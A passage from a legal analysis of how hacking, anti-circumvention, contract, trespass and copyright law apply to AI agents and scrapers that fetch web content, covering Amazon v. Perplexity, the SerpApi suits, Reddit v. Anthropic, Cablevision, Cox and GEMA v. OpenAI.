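Amazon had also sued under California's Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), which defines access more broadly, to include causing input to a computer or data processing with it. The law applies both to someone who accesses a computer without permission and to someone who causes a computer to be accessed.

The panel nonetheless held that the two claims "rise and fall together". It reasoned that California's law still concerns the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, here the user. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the ruling overall but notes that the panel's reasoning was largely the same under both statutes, even though the CDAFA is broader.

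This seems the least secure part of the decision. A company whose servers choose each click plausibly causes input to Amazon's computers, even if the clicks travel through someone else's browser. The user causes the input too, but more than one person can cause the same event. California's own courts have the final word on the state's law, and they could read it differently.

### The limits of the ruling, and Amazon's next move

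The panel wrote that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI". It decided only how likely Amazon was to succeed, based on the evidence so far, and it confined the holding to "access" by this Assistant on Amazon.com. It left tort claims open, and a footnote says Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. According to Cooley, the panel also noted that a more autonomous agent, or one that communicates more directly with a website's servers, could still create liability under the two statutes.

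On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI* quotes Amazon's description of Comet as "uniquely reckless". The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

Eleven days later Amazon filed an amended complaint in the trial court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon now relies more on contract law than on hacking law, and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something inconsistent with what its own servers did. The accusation is unproven and is hard to reconcile with the concession by Amazon's expert. But if Amazon could show that Perplexity's servers had contacted Amazon's, the panel would lose its main ground for distinguishing *Power Ventures*.

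Amazon had begun blocking another agent, Meta's Muse, the evening before. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a notice that continued access by an unauthorised AI agent violated the Conditions of Use they had agreed to. Amazon objected that Muse does not identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said in its launch announcement that Muse can't see passwords, which go into secure storage. An Amazon spokesperson argued that apps that buy things for customers should respect a business's decision whether to take part, as food delivery apps do with restaurants.

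### The same reasoning on other routes

The Ninth Circuit considered only an agent working in the user's own browser. A browser extension such as Claude for Chrome would probably get the same treatment, as long as its provider's servers exchange messages only with the extension. In the restaurant example, the user would then be the one who entered the news site and the blog. This conclusion is weaker if the user has told the agent to "post something interesting every week" and is asleep when it posts. It is weaker still for pages that the provider's servers fetch themselves, as Perplexity's user-triggered fetcher does.

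An agent that runs in a browser on the provider's servers, such as ChatGPT Agent, is much closer to *Power Ventures*. The provider's machine contacts the news site, so the provider can't rely on the fact that protected Perplexity. Cooley warns that agents carry more risk when they don't use the user's computer as a relay. The provider could still argue that the user enters the site by directing the remote browser, which the panel did not need to decide. Even if the provider did access the site, the newspaper would have to prove the other elements, including a lack of authorisation, which is harder to show for an open article than for a page behind a login.

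ChatGPT Agent identifies itself to sites and Comet's Assistant does not, yet ChatGPT Agent seems more exposed to liability on the element of access, simply because it runs on OpenAI's machines. WSGR concludes from the opinion that operators should avoid direct connections between their own systems and the sites their tools use. Providers therefore have an incentive to move their agents onto users' machines, which will also make the agents harder for sites to detect.

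Access is usually easy to establish when an agent uses a programming interface and a key, because the agent's software calls the generator directly. If the call comes from the agent provider's server, the provider has probably accessed the generator, even if the user is billed. But the call is normally authorised, because the generator issued the key for software to use. Legal trouble is more likely after the generator has withdrawn its permission. If it bans an agent provider and that provider keeps calling with keys borrowed from users, the case would look much like *Power Ventures*, where the users' consent did not protect the company.

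When one agent hands the job to another, the first agent's provider takes little risk by making the request, because the second agent's operator invited it by advertising the agent's skills. The case is harder if the second agent then enters a photo library that has refused it. The second agent's operator probably accessed the library under the panel's reasoning, because its servers contacted the library. The first provider never contacted the library, and it would be hard to show that the user intentionally accessed a site they didn't know was involved. The panel could treat Comet's user as the person entering Amazon partly because that user had asked for something from Amazon.

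### If the user entered, is the user liable?

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and published McCarthy's post on his blog, asks what the ruling means for Perplexity's users. If the user accessed Amazon, Amazon might bring its claims under the CFAA and the California statute against the user instead. The panel had worried that users could be prosecuted for helping Perplexity, but its ruling treats them as the ones who accessed Amazon.

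Users have a defence that Perplexity may lack. Under *Van Buren*, a person who is allowed into part of a computer does not exceed their authorisation by using what is there for an improper purpose. Amazon's customers are allowed into their own accounts, and it would be hard to argue that entering with a forbidden tool makes it hacking. That might change if Amazon had closed the account or told the customer to keep out.

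Breach of contract is the more realistic danger. A customer who clicked to accept terms that ban unauthorised agents, and then sends one in, has probably broken those terms. Because one purchase causes little loss, the service is more likely to close the account than to sue. The customer may bear the consequences of breaking a ban they never read, while the company that designed the agent to enter without identifying itself faces none under the CFAA.

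Goldman compares the case with *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, a 2007 dispute over tickets for a Hannah Montana tour. The facts remain unclear, but on Goldman's reading RMG gave its software to ticket brokers, who used it to quickly buy scarce tickets. RMG kept helping the brokers, for example by relaying their purchase requests through internet addresses associated with RMG, which made the requests harder to block. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories.

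Goldman suggests that the Ninth Circuit's reasoning may mean Ticketmaster should have pursued only the brokers, or that *RMG* may mean Amazon should beat Perplexity on some theory other than the CFAA. The relaying in *RMG* offers a way to reconcile the cases, because requests that pass through a company's own addresses are much closer to direct contact than anything the panel found in Comet. A provider could easily lose the protection of the Ninth Circuit's reasoning if it started routing its users' requests through its own network to avoid blocks.

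Goldman expects courts to look closely at how each provider helps its users, and to hold the provider responsible once that help passes a threshold that nobody has yet defined. Copyright law has a similar uncertainty. In *Cablevision*, a court held that customers who pressed a button on a remote recording service had made the copies. Goldman warns that case-by-case rulings will be inconsistent and that the lawsuits will be expensive to defend, which matters more to a small agent developer than to Perplexity.

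The groups that filed briefs in the appeal disagreed about whether the injunction should stand. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, asked the court to reverse it in a brief that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and the AI research group EleutherAI joined (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and the Knight First Amendment Institute also sought reversal (*Brief of Amici Curiae American Civil Liberties Union*, 2026). News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, supported Amazon.

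Perplexity had told the court that Amazon's reading would let platforms use criminal law to block competing technology that their own users choose to install, according to PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* (2026). This is a strong argument against using the CFAA, since a site's commercial preference is a poor basis for a crime, but a much weaker one against a site's right to refuse an agent by other means. Goldman points out that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly, and that site operators need some legal power to exclude so they can fend off hostile attacks. But operators also tend to claim more of that power than they need, and people can't be expected to check for permission before every ordinary visit to a website.

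## What have scraping lawsuits decided about barriers and server load?

Website owners with weak claims under hacking law often turn to contract law, as Amazon did. They have also relied on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, and on trespass to chattels, an old tort that protects movable property such as servers. Most of the defendants have been scrapers, companies that copy web pages in bulk. Many of the rulings are on motions to dismiss, where the judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim. Applying these cases to an agent that opens a few pages for one person therefore takes some inference.

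### What counts as a digital lock

Section 1201(a) protects measures that control access to a work, such as a password on a newspaper's articles. It bans bypassing such a measure and supplying tools or services designed to bypass it. Section 1201(b) protects measures that limit what people do with a work once they have it, such as software that stops a subscriber from copying a film they are allowed to watch. It bans only the supply of tools. Someone who bypasses a copy restriction and copies the film has usually infringed the copyright anyway, so Congress had little reason to ban the act separately.

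Section 1201(a) covers a technical measure if people normally have to apply some information or process, "with the authority of the copyright owner", to reach the work. A plaintiff must show a working barrier, a copyrighted work behind it, and the owner's authority for it. The plaintiff can then claim between $200 and $2,500 for each act of circumvention without proving financial loss. For automated traffic, the total can be enormous. SerpApi, a company with about 42 staff that sells copies of Google's search results, calculated that the minimum would be $7.06 trillion based on Google's own count of its queries, according to Novaknown's *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time* (2026).

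On 15 December 2025, Judge Sidney Stein of the federal trial court in Manhattan ruled that robots.txt is not the kind of lock that section 1201 protects. He dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had violated the section by crawling its sites against the file's instructions, comparing the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. Barry Sookman's *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (2025) describes this as the first ruling on the question in AI copyright litigation. Stein also accepted that a publisher can sue over infringing text in a chatbot's answers, so a company that ignores robots.txt may still face an ordinary copyright claim.

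Stein's reasoning should also cover user-triggered fetches, since robots.txt can't stop those either. It doesn't help an operator that gets past a network block or a bot check, because those do reject requests.

### Google's claim against SerpApi

In January 2025 Google launched SearchGuard, a bot check that sends a test to browsers Google doesn't recognise. An ordinary person's browser passes without the person noticing, while automated systems working at scale usually fail. In December 2025 Google sued SerpApi, alleging that the company gets past SearchGuard to make hundreds of millions of queries a day.

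Chief Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, of the federal trial court for Northern California, dismissed the suit on 20 July 2026. PPC Land's *Google loses DMCA bid to treat search scraping like DVD piracy* (2026) attributes much of the outcome to Google's own complaint, which described its results as compilations of publicly available information, "often" accompanied by an information box that "may contain some copyrighted content". The judge held that SearchGuard doesn't control access to a protected work when a results page contains nothing copyrighted, and she dismissed that part of the case for good.

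Some results pages contain a copyrighted item, such as a licensed photograph of a baseball player. Google had not alleged facts showing that the photograph's owner had authorised SearchGuard. It argued that its licence to display the photograph implied this authority, but it hadn't told the court the licence's terms. The judge let Google try again on this part.

SerpApi lost several other arguments. The judge held that Google could sue without owning the copyrights, because the statute allows a suit by "any person injured". She also found that Google had adequately alleged circumvention, and that a company can break the law by providing a circumvention service even if it doesn't sell one. Google also complained of the cost of answering billions of automated queries, but that cost couldn't make up for what was missing from its claim about copyrighted works.

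Google filed an amended complaint on 10 August. PPC Land's *SerpApi faces revived Google scraping claims built on Reddit licensing terms* (2026) lists the complaint's new sources of authority: a licence from the discussion site Reddit, agreements with two unnamed content owners, and Google's privacy policy, which promises to protect users' content from unauthorised access. Novaknown reports that the judge rejected all four on 9 November. Schwartz stresses in *Google Loses Another Round in Legal Battle Against SerpApi Over Search Scraping* (2026) that the judge did not rule SerpApi's scraping lawful. She gave Google until 30 November to amend the complaint once more or lose the case permanently.

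### Reddit's claim over the same barrier

Two months before Google sued SerpApi, Reddit sued SerpApi, two other scraping companies and Perplexity. Reddit licenses its posts to Google, which shows extracts in search results. Reddit accused SerpApi of getting past SearchGuard to copy those results, and Perplexity of using SerpApi's tool to obtain Reddit posts for its answers. Reddit (2025) alleged that the scraping companies had accessed almost three billion results pages containing Reddit material in two weeks of July 2025.

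On 31 July 2026, eleven days after Google's first loss, Judge Paul Engelmayer of the Manhattan court let Reddit's main DMCA claims proceed. Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) details his reasoning. SerpApi had argued that extracts in search results are too short to be copyrighted. Engelmayer replied that the rule against copyrighting short phrases applies to names, titles and slogans of a few words, whereas these extracts could be several sentences long.

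The defendants also argued more generally that a measure can't "control access" to pages that any person can read freely. Engelmayer disagreed, comparing SearchGuard to a door with facial recognition that opens for the residents of a house and stays shut for other visitors. A page can therefore be open to the public and still be locked to software, including AI agents.

However, the judge dismissed the claim under section 1201(b) because SearchGuard controls access to the posts and does not restrict copying. It has no effect on what visitors do with the posts once they get in.

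Masnick (2026), in *Judge Rejects Google's Attempt To DMCA Its Way Out Of Being Scraped*, objects to both lawsuits as attempts to put a toll booth on the open web. He adds that Reddit's users own the copyright in their posts, and that SerpApi copied pages from Google's site, not Reddit's. On the legal objections, Engelmayer found that Reddit itself wrote tens of thousands of posts and comments, and that the statute protects anyone whose injury is of the kind Congress had in mind. He also found that Reddit plausibly alleged lost profits, since a company that can use SerpApi has less reason to buy a licence from Reddit. Masnick's policy objection is harder to answer, because a bot check that blocks an AI company also blocks researchers and small developers.

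### Why the two courts reached different results

At first the rulings were easy to reconcile. Google had claimed only that it "has licenses", while Reddit described the terms of its agreement with Google, which restricted how others could use the posts and obliged Google to protect them. Engelmayer distinguished Google's case on this ground. He also considered a general authority to protect the material sufficient, since it would be impractical to expect partners to rewrite a licence every time one of them introduces a new security method, according to the Ars Technica report quoted in Pixel Envy's *SerpApi's Motion to Dismiss Reddit Lawsuit Fails*.

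The November order weakens this explanation, because by then Google had described its Reddit licence too, including a term directing it "not to enable third parties to extract and independently commercialize the licensed content". Gonzalez Rogers still found that the licence did not show that the copyright owners had authorised SearchGuard. The two judges may have ruled differently because Reddit could point to its user agreement, in which the people who own the posts grant rights to Reddit, and so could trace the authority from the writers to Google. Or they may disagree about how specific the authority must be. Trial court rulings don't bind other courts, so an appeal may be needed to settle the question.

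internetcases' *Reddit DMCA anticircumvention decision strengthens the value of structured data licensing* draws the practical lesson that site owners should write down who may use their data and who may protect it. A newspaper that writes its own articles would find this much easier than Google did. If it puts a bot check in front of those articles, the work is plainly copyrighted and the owner has plainly authorised the barrier. The freelancer in the restaurant example could complicate matters, but a clause in the freelancer's contract could easily solve that.

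### Buying what someone else fetched

Perplexity said it was too far removed from the alleged wrong to be liable. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports the company's argument that section 1201 does not provide for secondary liability and that merely buying scraped data breaks no law.

According to Loeb & Loeb, Engelmayer held that Reddit had plausibly alleged that Perplexity itself engaged in circumvention, because it allegedly set the parameters and "conduct[ed] the actual queries itself" using SerpApi's technology. On this reading, the ban on supplying tools applies to SerpApi and the ban on using them to Perplexity. Reddit still has to prove its allegations against both companies.

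So the ruling leaves room for Perplexity's argument when a company buys a finished collection of posts and had no part in how the seller gathered them, because that company hasn't obviously used a circumvention tool. A company that sends a live query through a scraper's programming interface and gets the results a second later looks much more like Perplexity. AI agents usually need live queries because they look things up after the user asks. An agent provider that buys search results therefore has reason to find out how its supplier gets them. It may also face a conspiracy claim, since Engelmayer let Reddit pursue one based on an alleged agreement to circumvent.

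The user is a less likely defendant. Someone who asks Perplexity a question doesn't choose SerpApi or set its parameters, and probably has never heard of it. The user's liability is less clear when an agent working in their own browser gets past a bot check. Under hacking law, the Ninth Circuit treated Comet's user as the one who entered Amazon's site, and a court could likewise say that the user got past the barrier. But Engelmayer looked at who configured and ran the queries, and that approach would favor holding the provider responsible if its servers choose the agent's actions. A user found liable could ask the judge to reduce or cancel the damages, but would have to prove that they had no reason to know of the violation.

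Courts also disagree about whether circumvention must be connected to copyright infringement. The Ninth Circuit doesn't require a connection, but the Federal Circuit did in a dispute over garage door openers. Engelmayer didn't choose between them, because he thought Reddit met the stricter test. The choice of test could decide a case about an agent that gets past a bot check only to tell its user a restaurant's opening hours, which nobody can copyright.

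### Contract, and the importance of logging in

A site can defeat a scraper in contract even after doing badly under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal hacking law, as happened in *hiQ v. LinkedIn*, the best-known scraping dispute in the United States. hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit held, at the preliminary injunction stage, that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the Act applies to pages that anyone can view. Later that year the trial judge, Edward Chen, found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using contractors who created fake accounts, though he left some of hiQ's defences for trial. The companies settled in December 2022, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban on scraping LinkedIn.

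To do that, it needs a contract that covers the visit. Chen ruled on this question in *Meta v. Bright Data* in January 2024, this time after the parties had gathered evidence. Bright Data, a scraping company, had Facebook and Instagram accounts, so it had accepted Meta's terms. Meta couldn't show that Bright Data had scraped while logged in. Chen held that the terms governed account holders' use of Facebook and Instagram, and that Bright Data wasn't using its accounts when it viewed public pages while logged out, as anyone could. Meta dropped the case a month later.

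For an agent, the distinction depends on whose account, if any, it is logged in to. An agent that uses its user's newspaper subscription is working under terms the user accepted. If a fetcher on the AI provider's server opens a free article without logging in, there may be no contract, even if the user has a subscription. But Chen was interpreting Meta's wording, and another site could write terms meant to cover every visitor, subject to the usual doubts about whether browsewrap terms are enforceable.

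As with Amazon's terms, a site can usually bring a contract claim only against the user, not the agent provider. The site can try to sue the provider for interference with contract, but it must prove that the provider knew of the contract and intentionally caused the user to break it. A letter like the one Amazon sent Perplexity would help prove that the provider knew.

### When copyright law overrides the contract

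Even a clear breach may not be enough if the site's real complaint is about copying. Federal copyright law overrides (preempts) state-law claims that amount to copyright claims under another name. Judge William Alsup applied a version of this principle in May 2024 in *X v. Bright Data*. X, formerly Twitter, had sued over the scraping and sale of public posts, which its users own and license to X only non-exclusively. Alsup dismissed the complaint, reasoning that if X could use its terms to forbid copying, it would be running a private copyright system over other people's work and could block copying that federal law allows as fair use. In November he let X revise its claims about server strain, which concern its machines rather than the posts.

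Other courts are more willing to enforce such terms, reasoning that a promise adds something that copyright law lacks, and the question is unsettled. Preemption has also defeated claims that don't depend on a promise. Judge Engelmayer dismissed Reddit's claims for unjust enrichment and unfair competition because they were, in substance, complaints about unauthorised copying.

This could help a defendant if a site sues over a summary that a user's agent wrote from one of the site's pages. The defendant can argue that the claim belongs in copyright law, where fair use is available. The defence is much weaker against a term about conduct, such as a ban on automated logins or a limit on requests per hour.

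### How much harm must the traffic do?

Trespass to chattels, which is intentional interference with someone else's movable property, is the legal theory that deals most directly with server load. The two leading cases on computers differ over how serious the interference must be.

In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), the website Bidder's Edge copied eBay's listings so that shoppers could compare auctions in one place. It sent about 100,000 requests a day, at most 1.53% of eBay's total. Although eBay didn't show that this had slowed its service, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction. He reasoned that Bidder's Edge was using capacity that belonged to eBay, and that if other companies did the same, eBay's systems could slow down or fail.

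The California Supreme Court took a stricter view of what counts as trespass in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). Ken Hamidi, a former employee, had sent six critical emails to as many as 35,000 Intel workers over nearly two years. Intel complained mainly about the time its staff spent reading and discussing them. The court held, by four votes to three, that the emails were not a trespass because they had neither damaged Intel's computers nor impaired their functioning. It could still accept the result in *eBay* because it read that case as involving a threat to how the computers worked. But *Hamidi* leaves little support for the idea that using a small amount of a computer's capacity is a trespass in itself.

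The Ninth Circuit has since narrowed what counts as property in a claim of trespass to chattels. In *Best Carpet Values v. Google* (2024), businesses objected that Google's Android app placed search results over their websites. Inside Class Actions' *Ninth Circuit Dismisses Website Framing Claim as Preempted by Copyright* (2024) explains that the court did not regard copies of a website as chattels. A site suing under this tort has to show harm to the machines, so it can't use the tort to complain that a browser agent hides its adverts on the user's screen.

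Suppose that 5,000 people a day ask their agents to compare prices on one auction site, and each agent opens 20 pages. Together the agents send 100,000 requests a day, as many as Bidder's Edge did. If they work in the users' own browsers, a court may see 5,000 separate visitors, each opening no more pages than a keen shopper might in an evening, and none impairing the site individually. Courts have sometimes held several polluters liable for harm that none would have caused alone, but it would be a stretch to apply this to thousands of users who don't know of one another.

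The site has a better case if all the requests come from the agent provider's servers, because one company is responsible for the whole load. It could also use the argument from *eBay* that the harm would grow if other companies did the same, which is more persuasive now that several large companies run such agents. Under *Hamidi* it would still need evidence that its servers had slowed or soon would. An average of 100,000 requests a day is just over one a second, which would barely affect a large modern site, although a burst of requests might overwhelm a small one.

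Cloud hosting also makes trespass harder to prove. Many sites rent capacity that expands automatically, so heavy traffic raises their bills without slowing them down. Site operators have measured these costs, but *Hamidi* requires harm to the computer. A court could well treat a larger bill as the kind of economic loss that Intel failed to recover. If the hosting company owns the servers, the site would also have to show that it has enough of a right to them to sue. A trespass claim therefore seems weak against ordinary user-triggered fetches, but plausible against a provider whose agents repeatedly knock a site offline.

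### Reddit's case against Anthropic

Reddit's suit against Anthropic could test several of these theories together. Reddit sued in a California state court in June 2025, claiming breach of contract, unjust enrichment, trespass to chattels, interference with contract and unfair competition. It alleged that Anthropic's bots had visited Reddit more than 100,000 times after Anthropic said it had stopped them. Anthropic denied the claims and moved the case to federal court, arguing that they were really copyright claims. Reddit asked the federal court to send the case back. At the end of 2025, no court had ruled on whether the claims were valid.

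The trespass claim looks difficult to win on those numbers. Bidder's Edge made about as many requests in one day as Reddit attributes to Anthropic over months, and Reddit serves more than 100 million users a day. Engelmayer's ruling also counts against the unjust enrichment and unfair competition claims, although a California court needn't follow it. The remaining claim is breach of contract, for which Reddit must show that Anthropic agreed to its terms and that copyright law doesn't override them. The complaint is mostly about collecting training data, so a win for Reddit wouldn't automatically apply to pages Claude opens at a user's request.

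| Theory | What the site must prove | Who can be sued |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past an access control, section 1201(a)(1) | A working barrier, a copyrighted work behind it, the owner's authority for the barrier, and circumvention | Whoever circumvents it, which may include a company that runs queries through another firm's tool |
| Supplying a tool to get past an access control, section 1201(a)(2) | The same kind of barrier, and a tool or service designed or marketed to defeat it | The supplier, such as a scraping service |
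| Supplying a tool to defeat a copy restriction, section 1201(b) | A measure that limits copying or other use after access, and a tool designed or marketed to defeat it | The supplier |
| Breach of contract | Agreement to the terms, a breach and resulting loss; copyright law must not override the claim | Whoever accepted the terms, usually the user with the account |
| Interference with contract | A contract with the user, the provider's knowledge of it, and intentional conduct that caused a breach and loss | The agent provider |
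| Trespass to chattels | In California, intentional interference that damages the servers or impairs their functioning, or threatens to | Whoever sends the traffic, most plausibly a provider using its own servers |

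## Who makes the copy when an agent asks a service for a derivative work?

A site that can't win a claim based on its barriers or its terms may still have a copyright claim over what the agent produced. If the summary or the picture in the restaurant example infringes, the rights holder has to show who made it. US courts look for the person whose action caused the copy. Early European answers on AI depend more on who controlled the system and what they did to prevent copying.

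### When does a summary, translation or picture infringe?

Copyright protects an author's expression, including the wording and structure, but not the facts. Anyone may report that inspectors gave the restaurant a warning, so a summary that states the facts in new words is lawful. One that follows the article sentence by sentence and swaps in synonyms probably isn't. A translation nearly always needs permission because it carries over the author's expression throughout. A picture based on the article's description of a kitchen may copy nothing protected, but one that closely imitates the newspaper's photograph copies protected expression.

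US courts ask whether the new work is substantially similar to the protected parts of the old one. In October 2025, Judge Stein let authors pursue a claim over ChatGPT's output, which included a detailed summary of *A Game of Thrones*. A month later, Judge Colleen McMahon of the same court let publishers sue the AI company Cohere over summaries that allegedly followed their articles closely enough to replace them. Both rulings were on motions to dismiss, and fair use could still excuse the copying.

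### From *Netcom* to *Cablevision*

Direct infringement in the United States doesn't depend on knowledge or intent, so someone who copies a song by accident has still infringed. If courts applied that rule literally to computer networks, every company whose equipment handled a pirated file would be liable. Courts therefore require volitional conduct, meaning the defendant must have done the act that caused the copy, whether or not they wanted to infringe.

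The rule that direct infringement needs "some element of volition or causation" comes from *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom* (1995). Dennis Erlich, a Scientology minister turned critic, posted writings by the church's founder to an online discussion group. Erlich's bulletin board service reached the internet through Netcom, whose computers automatically stored the posts for 11 days. Judge Ronald Whyte compared Netcom to the owner of a photocopier who lets the public use it. He held that Netcom had not directly infringed, because it had only run a system that copied whatever its users sent. But he let the church's organisations try to prove contributory infringement, because they had warned Netcom about the posts and Netcom had not removed them.

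*Cablevision* (2008) applied the idea to a video recorder that customers controlled by remote. The cable company Cablevision planned to keep the recordings on its own servers. When a customer picked a programme and pressed record, the system would save a separate copy for that customer. The US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind the federal courts in New York, held that the customer made the copy. It saw a significant difference between asking an employee to operate a copying machine and giving a command to a system that obeys automatically. The court also considered that Cablevision selected the channels but not the programmes on them, so it had less control than a video-on-demand service that picks each film.

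Owning and running every machine that made the copies did not make Cablevision the copier. Under hacking law, by contrast, the Ninth Circuit's ruling on Comet depended on whose computers contacted Amazon's. An agent provider that moves its browser from the user's laptop to its own servers could therefore weaken its hacking-law defence while keeping much the same copyright defence.

An AI agent doesn't fit either side of the Second Circuit's comparison well, because it is a machine that responds automatically, like the recorder, but it also interprets an instruction and works out how to carry it out, as an employee would. The court had no reason to consider such a machine in 2008.

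Later cases gave more weight to who chose the material. *American Broadcasting Companies v. Aereo* (2014) concerned a service that let subscribers watch broadcast television over the internet through small remote antennas. The Supreme Court held that Aereo itself performed the programmes, even though each subscriber selected what to watch, because it closely resembled a cable company. Justice Antonin Scalia, dissenting, would have applied the volition rule. He explained that video-on-demand services respond automatically to users, as photocopiers do, but differ from photocopiers because they "choose the content."

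In *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), the Ninth Circuit drew a similar line within one website. The property site Zillow was not directly liable for photographs that others supplied and its system displayed automatically, but it was liable for displaying photographs that its own moderators had selected and tagged for a searchable collection. The same year, in a case against the fashion site Polyvore, the Second Circuit sent a claim back to the lower court over extra copies that the site's software had made in different sizes, because there was evidence that users had never asked for them. An agent's job can easily produce extra copies that its user never asked for.

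### Perplexity's argument that its users make the copies

Perplexity has used the volition rule against several publishers. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Asks Judge to Ax User Infringement Claim in AI Suit* (2025) reports that Perplexity moved to dismiss part of a suit by Encyclopaedia Britannica and Merriam-Webster. It cited a Second Circuit decision to argue that the end user, not the provider, engages in volitional conduct when extracting copyrighted material with certain technology. It made a similar argument against The New York Times and the Chicago Tribune in February 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity AI Seeks to Trim NYT, Chicago Tribune Copyright Suits* (2026), Perplexity attributed the infringing answers to "highly atypical, litigation-driven" queries, suggesting that people had typed them to create evidence for a lawsuit.

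The argument that the user makes the copy is fairly strong when a query names an article and asks for its full text, because the user has chosen the work and asked for a copy, much as Cablevision's customer did. If the publisher's own staff typed the query, the publisher also has to explain why it should recover for a copy it requested.

The argument that the user makes the copy is weaker for an ordinary question. Suppose someone asks Perplexity what happened at the restaurant and gets an answer that closely follows the newspaper's text. They didn't choose the newspaper, and may not have known that it had covered the story. Perplexity's system searched, selected the article and wrote the answer. Publishers can argue that Perplexity is therefore more like a video-on-demand service than a recorder, and that it has even more control than a video-on-demand service, because that service's customers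 pick the film.

Perplexity can reply that nobody at the company looked at the question or picked the article, whereas Zillow had human moderators. It can add that its software handles every query by the same rules, so treating the selection of an article as Perplexity's choice would arguably make every search engine a direct infringer. That is a fair point about automatic ranking, but someone at Perplexity decided that the product should fetch articles and compose answers from them. Cablevision made no comparable decision about the content of a recording.

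Perplexity's description of the queries as atypical is also in tension with *Cablevision*. Under that decision, the frequency of a request shouldn't matter, since Cablevision expected its customers to press record. And if users are responsible because their behaviour was atypical, that does little to show who is responsible for answers to typical questions.

Even if the user makes the answer, somebody made the copies the system needed to write it. Perplexity's motion against Britannica targeted the claim over outputs. In *Cablevision*, the court held that a buffer storing no more than 1.2 seconds of programming at a time didn't hold the work long enough to count as a copy. A retrieved article usually stays in a language model's context much longer. A user who asks a general question probably doesn't know these copies exist, which makes it harder to say the user caused them.

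### What *Cox* leaves for suing the provider

The volition question has mattered more since the Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony* in 2026. Record companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, more than 160,000 notices about subscribers who shared music illegally. In 2019, a jury awarded the companies $1 billion, partly because Cox kept serving subscribers it knew were infringing. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning because Cox had not intended the infringement.

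Before *Cox*, a publisher that failed to show volitional conduct by the provider could still argue that the provider knew about the infringement and materially contributed to it. Judge Whyte left that argument open in *Netcom*. Now, if the user makes the copy, the publisher needs evidence that the provider encouraged infringement, such as an advertisement promising subscribers-only articles for free. The alternative is to show that the service is tailored to infringement, but a rights holder will rarely be able to show this for general-purpose agents and generators because they have many lawful uses.

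A rights holder can still claim vicarious liability, but would have to prove that the provider profited directly from the infringement and could supervise the user's conduct. In 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit threw out the vicarious part of the verdict against Cox because subscribers paid the same monthly fee whether or not they infringed, so Cox did not profit directly from infringement. A flat subscription to an AI assistant looks similar. A rights holder has a stronger argument against a generator that charges for each picture, because it earns money from every infringing one. A filter that checks prompts and outputs helps to prove that the provider could supervise the user's conduct.

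### Goodyear's proposal to treat the AI system as the infringer

In a fall 2024 essay in Issues in Science and Technology, *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, Michael P. Goodyear proposed a different way to divide fault. In the essay's example, a student called Shane asks Claude only for generic love song lyrics, sets them to music and posts a recording on YouTube, where it gets 100,000 views. Shane doesn't realise that the lyrics resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story", and Anthropic has no interest in producing an infringing song.

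Goodyear argues that in most such cases neither the user nor the developer acted with volition, because the system determined the expression. The Copyright Office reasons similarly when it refuses to register AI-generated works because neither person controls the specific expression. Goodyear therefore argues that the law should treat the AI system as a fictitious legal person and the direct infringer. Users and developers would be secondarily liable for their own conduct, such as encouraging the system to infringe. A developer that learned of a specific problem, such as Shane's lyrics, would have to take steps to prevent similar infringements, which Goodyear calls "notice-and-revision".

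The proposal avoids punishing Shane for something Shane could hardly have noticed. It also gives the developer a reason to fix known problems without making it answer for every unpredictable output. But the duty to revise depended on contributory liability based on knowledge and material contribution, which the Supreme Court has since rejected in *Cox*. A developer that ignored a notice would not have intended infringement for that reason alone, so Congress would probably have to create the duty. Without it, a court that adopted the rest of the proposal would often leave the rights holder with nobody to sue except a direct infringer with no money.

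Courts also seem reluctant to treat software as a legal actor. The Ninth Circuit called Comet's Assistant a tool. The Guangzhou Internet Court, which Goodyear describes as the first to rule on infringement by generative AI, held the provider liable for pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. It would be unclear which system had infringed if one company's agent wrote the prompt and another company's model wrote the text.

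### *GEMA v. OpenAI*: control over the output

European courts have not adopted the volition rule. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, considered a remote recorder in *VCAST v. RTI* (2017). Users chose a television programme, and VCAST's system recorded it in cloud storage. The customer's choice had protected Cablevision, but the CJEU held that VCAST couldn't rely on the exception for private copying without the broadcasters' consent, because it also gave its users access to the programmes.

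The Munich Regional Court took a similarly broad view of a provider's role in *GEMA v. OpenAI* on 11 November 2025. GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and composers, sued over nine songs, including Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", after finding that ChatGPT could reproduce song lyrics exactly or with slight changes. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court found copies both in the model, which had memorised the lyrics, and in its answers.

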